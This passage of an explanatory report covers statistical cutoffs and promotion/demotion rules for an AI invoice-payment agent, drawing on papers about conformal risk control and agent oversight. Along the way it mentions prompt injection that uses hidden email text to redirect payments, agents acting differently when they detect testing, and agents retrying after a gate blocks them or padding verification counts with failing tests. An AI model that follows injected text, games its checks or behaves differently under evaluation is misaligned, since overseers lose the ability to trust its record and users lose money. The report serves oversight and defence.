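If five steps score 0.02 and one scores 0.30, the run scores 0.37. A plain average would be 0.07 and hide the risky step. The guarantee holds however the steps depend on one another, because it requires only that new runs resemble old ones.

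Opoku and Banahene count a run as failed if any step failed, even when the final answer was right. Under this rule, a run of the invoice agent would count as failed if the agent misspelt a search and then corrected it. The company could instead count only runs that led to a wrong payment, but it would then have to trace losses that appear later back to the run that caused them, as in the Marlow case.

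The method also monitors for drift, a change in the agent's work or surroundings. It gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones and reports how many old runs effectively support the cutoff. A separate alarm accumulates evidence that the risk is too high, and the company can check it after every step. If the alarm is set to go off when its value reaches 20, there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever go off while the risk is acceptable.

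The experiments used simulations and SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages, and none used a commercial language-model service. In the most realistic one, a program looked up a passage, sometimes called a counting tool, and then answered or stopped. Opoku and Banahene made the second half of the tasks much harder. The target was 8%, and these were the results on the harder half:

| What the method calibrated | Failed runs accepted, as a share of all runs |
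|---|---|
| The final answer only | 35.5% |
| The prompt and retrieval only | 14.5% |
| The whole run, without adjusting for drift | 22.9% |
| The whole run, adjusting for drift (ToolChain-CRC) | 5.5% |

ToolChain-CRC met the target by stopping 86.4% of the runs. About 40% of the 13.6% it accepted had failed, partly because retrieval failed in 91.4% of the tasks, which left few good runs to accept. The 5.5% figure counts those failures as a share of all runs, so a company that read only that figure would badly underestimate the failure rate among the runs it accepted.

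In this test, calibrating the whole run without the drift adjustment did worse than watching the prompt and retrieval. The drift adjustment seemed to matter much less in the simulations. In one, repeated 20 times, the rate fell from 11.0% with the final answer alone to 2.4% with the whole run, and to 1.9% with the drift adjustment added.

The guarantee is also much weaker under drift. In another test, with a target of 8%, the estimated allowance for drift and sampling error typically added 67.5 percentage points. The actual rate was only 0.3%, because the system stopped 97.7% of runs.

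### A separate cutoff for each kind of field

A run can also be too coarse a unit. A payment request might have five fields: the account, the amount, the date, the invoice number and a note. If the company limits errors to 1% of all fields, 5% of payments could still go to the wrong account, because every error could be in the account field.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting a separate cutoff for each role a field plays. Recipients and payment accounts are "targets", passwords and similar data are "credentials", and the text of an email is "content". The paper studies attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes what an agent does, for example by redirecting an invoice payment to a new account. Each field's score measures how much more the field resembles the untrusted text than the user's request.

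On one benchmark, a method that controlled the average violation rate across all fields kept it at 2.9%, below its 10% target, but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs by six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared several defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed when flagged calls were rejected |
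|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| Conformal control of the average | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| A fixed threshold for arguments, modelled on a system called PACT | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% |
| Conformal control for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% |

The separate cutoffs stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. Replacing a suspicious value with a trusted one, instead of rejecting the call, raised completion to 25.2%, still below the 32.3% for the PACT-style threshold. That threshold imitates only part of PACT, so the comparison doesn't show how the full system would have done.

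Most of the benefit seems to come from giving each role its own cutoff. When Rahman and colleagues tested unchanged cutoffs on eight new combinations of attacks and models, both the ordinary per-role cutoffs and the conformal ones met the 2% target in all eight. The conformal correction helped when they set new cutoffs from new data. Those cutoffs met the target 97.5% of the time with the correction and 89.4% without it.

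Setting a separate cutoff for each role requires enough records of that role. Even with no errors, n records can't support a target below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99. No model had more than 22 credential fields in a calibration set. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with targets and commands, but the guarantee then covers the group as a whole, not credentials alone. Fields of the same kind from one run may also share a cause, as payments can.

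### When new cases stop resembling old ones

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, or on the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from the same source. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the whole set. A random sample of last year's payments is exchangeable with the rest of that year's, but may not be exchangeable with next year's.

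*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that a new version of the agent breaks the assumption, because the same score may no longer mean the same risk. An attacker who studies the old cases before choosing a new one also breaks it.

A new group of suppliers can also raise the expected rate. Rahman and colleagues give an upper limit on this increase, which is the total variation distance between the old and new cases, a measure of how much the two groups differ. For example, if 95% of new payments are like the old ones and 5% are of an entirely new kind, a 1% target could become a rate of up to 6%. The company can rarely calculate this limit in advance, because it doesn't know how different next year's payments will be.

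The change can be large even between similar tasks. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot controllers, a threshold meant to flag 10% of decisions flagged 39% on another set of tasks. In Chen and Li's tests, the target was wrong answers on 6.5% of problems, but cutoffs from one set of mathematics problems let a smaller model submit wrong answers to 9.8% or 12.8% of another set, depending on how much text it could write.

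The threshold can also change behaviour. A forger who learns the limit may send invoices just below it, and the old record will contain few of those. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies this problem, where the mix of cases depends on the threshold. An agent can cause a similar change by trying another action after a gate blocks its first one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* therefore claims a conformal guarantee only when its monitor watches the robot without affecting how often it replans.

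Collecting new labelled cases and choosing a new cutoff restores the guarantee, but the new cutoff may also interfere with many harmless actions. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that their detector could no longer recognise by looking for copied text. A fixed threshold let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. New conformal cutoffs reduced the average to 0.04% but changed or blocked 84% of the harmless fields.

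### Targets that no cutoff can meet

Some targets are out of reach even when nothing changes. Suppose 9.6% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, as in the earlier five-step calculation, and the company wants at most 0.5% of unreviewed payments to be wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a system must hold back:

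(μ − α)/(M − α)

Here μ is the error rate before any review, α is the target error rate among cases that pass without review, and M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when counting errors. The company must review at least (0.096 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005), or 9.1%, of payments. That would be enough only if its risk score ranked every wrong payment above every right one. If the score were useless, the company would have to review everything.

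Kotte tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At targets of 20% or less, the three statistical methods could certify a cutoff in only 51, 72 and 80 combinations. They usually couldn't certify one because the models made too many errors. None of the certified cutoffs exceeded its target in the main test.

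Kotte then applied cutoffs from one dataset to another, where the models' error rates were 40% to 84%. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts its cutoff after each outcome also missed the target in 14 cases, although it had reduced violations from 15 of 25 cases to 1 when conditions changed gradually.

The adjusting method received outcomes only for the answers it let through. Kotte proves that if conditions can change in any way, no method with such limited feedback can guarantee that the error rate stays within a target while still letting answers through. A method that received every outcome stayed within the target in all 16 cases by stopping whenever it couldn't justify an answer. The invoice company's clerk can supply outcomes for held payments, but the company would also need to learn promptly whether each unreviewed payment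 was right, and a random audit checks only some of them.

A target miss rate can also be impossible to guarantee when too few errors are known. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) calibrates on known violations to limit the share it misses. With n known violations, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 1/(n + 1) unless it blocks everything. A company with 19 known wrong payments therefore couldn't guarantee that it would miss fewer than about 5% of future ones without blocking every payment.

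### Average losses and very large ones

Conformal risk control can also limit losses in dollars, but it needs a maximum loss. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of $10 per payment. Because the formula assumes that the next payment loses the maximum, the size of that maximum determines how many records the company needs before any payment can pass:

| Maximum loss on one payment | Added to the average with 300 records | Records needed, all without loss |
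|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6.64 | 199 |
| $12,000 | $39.87 | 1,199 |
| $200,000 | $664 | 19,999 |

Even when the company has enough records, an average can hide a very large loss. The average loss over 1,000 payments is $10 whether 100 of them lose $100 each or only one loses $10,000.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over only the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of payments, it is $100 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, but still requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) drops the assumption that conditions stay the same, but notes that the events that determine the worst losses are observed least often. For example, a company that has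 never lost $10,000 on a payment has little evidence about how often such a loss will occur.

A fixed cap on unreviewed payments needs no such evidence. If the payment software holds every payment over $2,000 for review, the company can't lose more than that on any single unreviewed payment, and it needs 199 clean records instead of 1,199 before it can use the $10 target. The company still needs a running total.

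## When should an agent's authority be raised or withdrawn?

A limit based on an agent's record should change when the record does. The company needs a promotion rule, which sets how much good evidence is needed to raise the limit, and a demotion rule, which sets what lowers it. Three papers from 2026 describe such rules in detail, but none tested its promotion rule on an agent in use.

### Three proposed rules

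Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each of an agent's skills its own level. At first the agent only watches people work. Once a person permits it, the agent writes drafts in isolation. At the next level its work takes effect after a person approves it, and at the top level it acts alone while a person handles exceptions. Each promotion after the first drafts has four conditions, measured over a window of consecutive outputs:

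- People corrected a smaller share of the outputs than they did three windows earlier.
- That share is no higher than a set cap.
- If the company has a validated automatic score for quality, enough of the outputs reach the pass mark.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

The system automatically lowers a skill's level if the correction rate rises above a second limit or if new inputs look too unfamiliar, and the agent must then meet all the conditions again. Weber and Taneja don't specify the length of the window or the limits. Their pilot only scored the quality of a model's answers, so it didn't test the promotion rule.

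The first condition can exclude reliable agents. An agent with no corrections three windows ago can't have fewer now, so one that never makes a mistake would never qualify. Suppose a window has 50 outputs, the cap is one correction, and people correct every error. An agent with a steady 1% error rate would meet the first two conditions 27% of the time, and one with a steady 5% rate would meet them 22% of the time. With the cap alone, they would qualify 91% and 28% of the time. The first condition works better for an agent that is still learning. One that had improved from a 10% error rate to 1% would meet both conditions about 90% of the time.

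*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines promotion more broadly, as any change that allows at least one request the old limits would have stopped. Halving the payment limit while adding a new group of suppliers would therefore count. The evidence for a promotion must still be valid and must apply to the agent and its conditions after the change. The agent can't judge that evidence itself, and its authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the person it acts for.

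Shajari's main example is paper trading, or trading with pretend money. Success there may show that an agent keeps to its limits, but it doesn't fully show how the agent would handle partly filled orders, a broker's system failing, or losses it can't reverse. Similarly, the invoice company would learn little from test payments to a dummy account about what its agent does when a real bank times out. Shajari suggests moving from simulation to small, closely watched real actions.

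Shajari tested withdrawing and restoring an agent's authority in simulated trading. When the market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation didn't cover, the software cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed permission for live trading. It restored both when normal conditions returned. Shajari didn't test raising an agent's authority step by step from a low starting point.

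*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels of authority for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent may return edits without step-by-step approval only if each claim that a task is complete is either supported by an independent check, such as a test run, or flagged as unverified in the agent's report. Several agents may build on one another's work only if such checks support at least 95% of completion claims.

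Current agents may be far from that target. In 45 real sessions by one developer, only 42% of the to-dos that an agent marked complete after editing had a check between the edit and the claim. The prototype also counts a failed test as proof, because it records only that a check ran, so an agent could reach 95% by running tests that fail. Khan and K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. They haven't yet built the software that would enforce the levels.

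### How often a promotion rule is wrong

Suppose promotion would raise the invoice agent's limit from $200 to $1,000. With a $6 review and a clerk who catches 60% of errors, those are the right limits for error rates of 5% and 1%. The company audits 50 payments of between $200 and $1,000 and promotes the agent if at most one was wrong. An agent with error rate q passes with probability

(1 − q)⁵⁰ + 50 × q × (1 − q)⁴⁹

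The company could also require three such windows in a row. The last two columns show how many payments an agent makes on average before promotion if the company keeps testing it.

| True error rate | Passes one window | Passes three in a row | Payments before promotion, one window | Payments before promotion, three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 75% | 55 | 181 |
| 2% | 74% | 40% | 68 | 286 |
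| 5% | 28% | 2% | 179 | 3,100 |

The stricter rule delays a good agent's promotion by about 126 payments. Reviewing a $600 payment costs $6. For an agent with a 1% error rate, each review prevents an average loss of $3.60, so the delay wastes about $300, plus the cost of the extra audits. For an agent with a 5% error rate, skipping a review saves $6 but loses an average of $18, so promoting that agent by mistake would cost a net $12,000 over 1,000 payments.

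The delay is a bigger problem for rare actions. At 200 payments a year, three windows take at least nine months.

Repeated testing weakens even the stricter rule, because the 2% figure applies to a single attempt. If the company keeps testing in blocks of 50 payments until the agent passes three in a row, an agent with a 5% error rate has a 26% chance of promotion within 1,000 payments and a 96% chance within 10,000. Testing overlapping windows would make promotion by luck even more likely.

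The company can limit the number of attempts, or base each new decision on that version's whole record, including the windows it failed. It could also require someone to fix the agent before another attempt, but a trivial change to the prompt shouldn't erase a bad record.

### Corrections and easy tasks

These figures assume that an audit finds every error. The Digital Apprentice counts corrections instead, so an inattentive clerk makes the agent look better. For an agent with a true error rate of 5%, the effect is large:

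| Share of errors the clerk corrects | Agent passes one window | Agent passes three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 2% |
| 60% | 56% | 17% |
| 30% | 83% | 57% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The clerk may also have a reason to stop correcting the agent, since each correction takes work and delays the promotion that would reduce the number of requests the clerk receives. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that reviewers may stop checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting errors. Basing promotion on audits would be safer, because the auditor doesn't gain from the agent's promotion.

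An agent can also earn a good record on easy work. If the team that runs the invoice agent can choose which invoices it gets, 50 clean typed ones will probably get it promoted, however badly it reads scans. Weber and Taneja use consecutive outputs from a single skill, which makes it harder to leave out failures. But "paying invoices" is a single skill that includes both typed invoices and scans. The company should set the mix of invoices before the test starts, and treat any that the agent hands to a person as untested.

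Some agents might behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Shajari notes that evidence from such a test could be genuine, current and from the right conditions, yet still overstate how well the agent will behave in real work. The scheme has no way to correct for this.

### When to withdraw authority

The company could demote the agent when its error rate rises or after a single severe event. A rising error rate is a sensible trigger for ordinary mistakes, such as a payment that leaves out a shipping charge, but waiting for a pattern of severe events would be reckless. If the agent tries to email the supplier file to a stranger, the company should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to send email, even if the software blocked the message. Shajari similarly allows for recording an isolated minor oddity but acting at once on credible evidence of something severe.

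Demotion should usually be faster than promotion because the two mistakes have different costs. In the $600 example, an unnecessary review wastes $2.40, while skipping a necessary one loses $12. Poor performance also takes fewer payments to detect than good performance takes to confirm. An agent with a 1% error rate makes three or more errors in 50 payments only 1.4% of the time, so three errors are strong evidence of a problem. Confirming that the rate is as low as 1% takes hundreds of payments.

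If the thresholds for promotion and demotion are too close, an agent near the boundary will keep moving between levels by chance. The usual remedy is a gap between them, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2% and the company audits payments in windows of 50:

| Promotion rule | Demotion rule | Changes of level per 100 windows | Time at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
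| At most 1 error | 2 or more errors | 39 | 74% |
| At most 1 error | 3 or more errors | 14 | 90% |
| At most 1 error in each of three windows | 3 or more errors | 11 | 69% |

The gap makes the levels more stable, but it also delays the demotion of a bad agent. If the agent's error rate rises to 5%, a window contains two or more errors 72% of the time but three or more only 46% of the time.

Once the agent makes payments on its own, no clerk corrects each one, and a falling correction rate may only mean that fewer people are checking. The company then has to rely on audits, which take time. If it audits one payment in ten, a window of 50 audited payments covers 500 payments. If three errors in a window trigger demotion, an agent with a 5% error rate would make about 1,090 payments before being demoted, and about 54 of them would be wrong. The company can demote the agent sooner by acting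 as soon as the third error appears, instead of waiting for the window to end, and by auditing more payments after the first error.

A demotion must also apply to actions the agent has already started. Suppose the agent queues a payment at noon for the 5 p.m. batch, and the company lowers its limit at 2 p.m. If the software checked the limit only at noon, the payment still goes out. Shajari's system attaches a version number to each authorisation and changes the number whenever the agent's authority changes. In a test, the system rejected an order with an old number before it reached a simulated broker. The version check can't recall a payment that a real bank has already accepted.

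Corrections can rise even when the agent hasn't got worse. Weber and Taneja distinguish between a change in the agent, a change in how people want the work done, and a change in the scoring. If the company starts refusing shipping charges that it used to pay, the clerk will correct many payments even though the agent hasn't changed. Restoring the clerk's review is still reasonable, but the company should update the agent's instructions instead of going back to an older model.

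### What survives an update

An evaluation of an agent's old version may not apply to the new one, even if it is still accurate about the old one. Shajari says the company can then withdraw the agent's authority until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the original evaluation explicitly covered this kind of change. In the simulated trading tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority.

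For the invoice agent, the second option might look like this:

| What changes | What probably still applies | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The behaviour of the fixed rules | All the agent's error rates, and the clerk's detection rate |
| The instructions for confirmation emails | Error rates for payments, if a separate model call writes the emails | Error rates for emails |
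| The connection to the bank | Error rates for reading and matching invoices | Error rates for payments, especially double payments |
| Only the suppliers, with the same agent | Error rates for existing suppliers | Error rates for new suppliers |

The clerk's detection rate appears in the first row because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The second row depends on how the company built the agent. If one model carries out all six steps in a single loop, the email instructions are in its prompt while it chooses the payment, so changing them could affect the choice of payment as well as the email.

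Frequent updates leave each version of an agent less time to operate after promotion. With monthly updates, each version makes only about 830 payments. Even if every payment counted towards the test, a version with a 1% error rate would need 181 payments on average to pass three windows, or about a fifth of all the payments it makes.

The company can save time by running the new version on old invoices for which it knows the correct handling. Khan and K S propose replaying identical tasks on different versions to detect harmful changes, but they haven't built the set of tasks. A replay can show whether a new model reads "Marlow" correctly, but not how the agent would respond to a bank or supplier whose replies depend on what the agent does.

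Agents that learn from corrections make this decision harder. The Digital Apprentice stores each correction and can use it within hours to guide later outputs, without changing the underlying model. Part of its track record therefore comes from before it had its latest corrections. A harmless correction shouldn't invalidate the whole record, but a company that never retests the agent would miss a bad one, such as a clerk's note that wrongly approves a supplier's new account.

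### Standing approvals

Standing approvals let future actions of a certain kind go ahead without another review. AWS calls them "persistent trust grants" and points out that they move human judgement from each action to the moment of the grant. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, form of input or resource, and recording it so that the company can audit and revoke it. Riskier actions should be ineligible or need fresh confirmation on a schedule. AWS advises against ever approving all future actions of one type without restrictions.

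The invoice company might approve one payment a week, of up to $400, to Marlow's current account if the invoice matches an order. Approval to "pay Marlow's invoices" would be too broad, because it would also cover a large payment to a fraudulent account.

AWS doesn't say how long a standing approval should last, but the company can calculate how much it could lose before the next renewal. If the account becomes wrong just after the approval is granted and nobody notices, a 90-day approval allows 13 payments, or $5,200, and a one-year approval allows $20,800.

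The approval should also end early if the facts behind it change, for example if the supplier has a new account number or the agent is demoted or given a new model. Otherwise an agent that has lost its general authority to pay alone could still pay hundreds of suppliers under old approvals. When the company renews an approval, the reviewer should see the payments made under it and any audit results, or renewal will become another request that people approve without reading.

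### Capability and permission

An agent that passes every test doesn't have to be promoted. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate five-level scales. The capability rating sets the highest permission level the agent could have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the company lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. The permitted level should never exceed the responsibility the organisation is willing to accept for the agent's actions.

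Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, each given authority one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, but a person approves consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks, but the company only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

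This separation lets a company withdraw permission for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. If the only clerk who can cancel payments is on holiday for two weeks, the invoice company can lower the agent's limit for that time and then raise it again without retesting the agent.

Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates for either system or compare different levels of permission, so their examples can't show that restricting the agents prevented losses. They also describe the data repairs as reversible but warn that a bad one could silently damage the data, so reversibility helps only if someone notices the damage.

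An agent's authority can depend heavily on which policy the organisation chooses. Shajari simulated two trading policies with the same evidence about an agent in unfamiliar market conditions. One limited orders to $1,000 and prohibited live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

The argument against promoting an agent based on its record is that the record only estimates how often the agent is wrong. It doesn't show who will answer to a supplier for a lost $12,000, or whether the owner will accept that risk. But a company that ignores the record may pay for unnecessary reviews indefinitely, and Zheng and colleagues themselves expect companies to allow more autonomy as their confidence grows. A poor record should therefore be enough to block a promotion, while a good one should only make the agent eligible. If the owner refuses to promote an eligible agent, they should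 say what would change their mind, such as insurance against misdirected payments or a second person who can cancel them.
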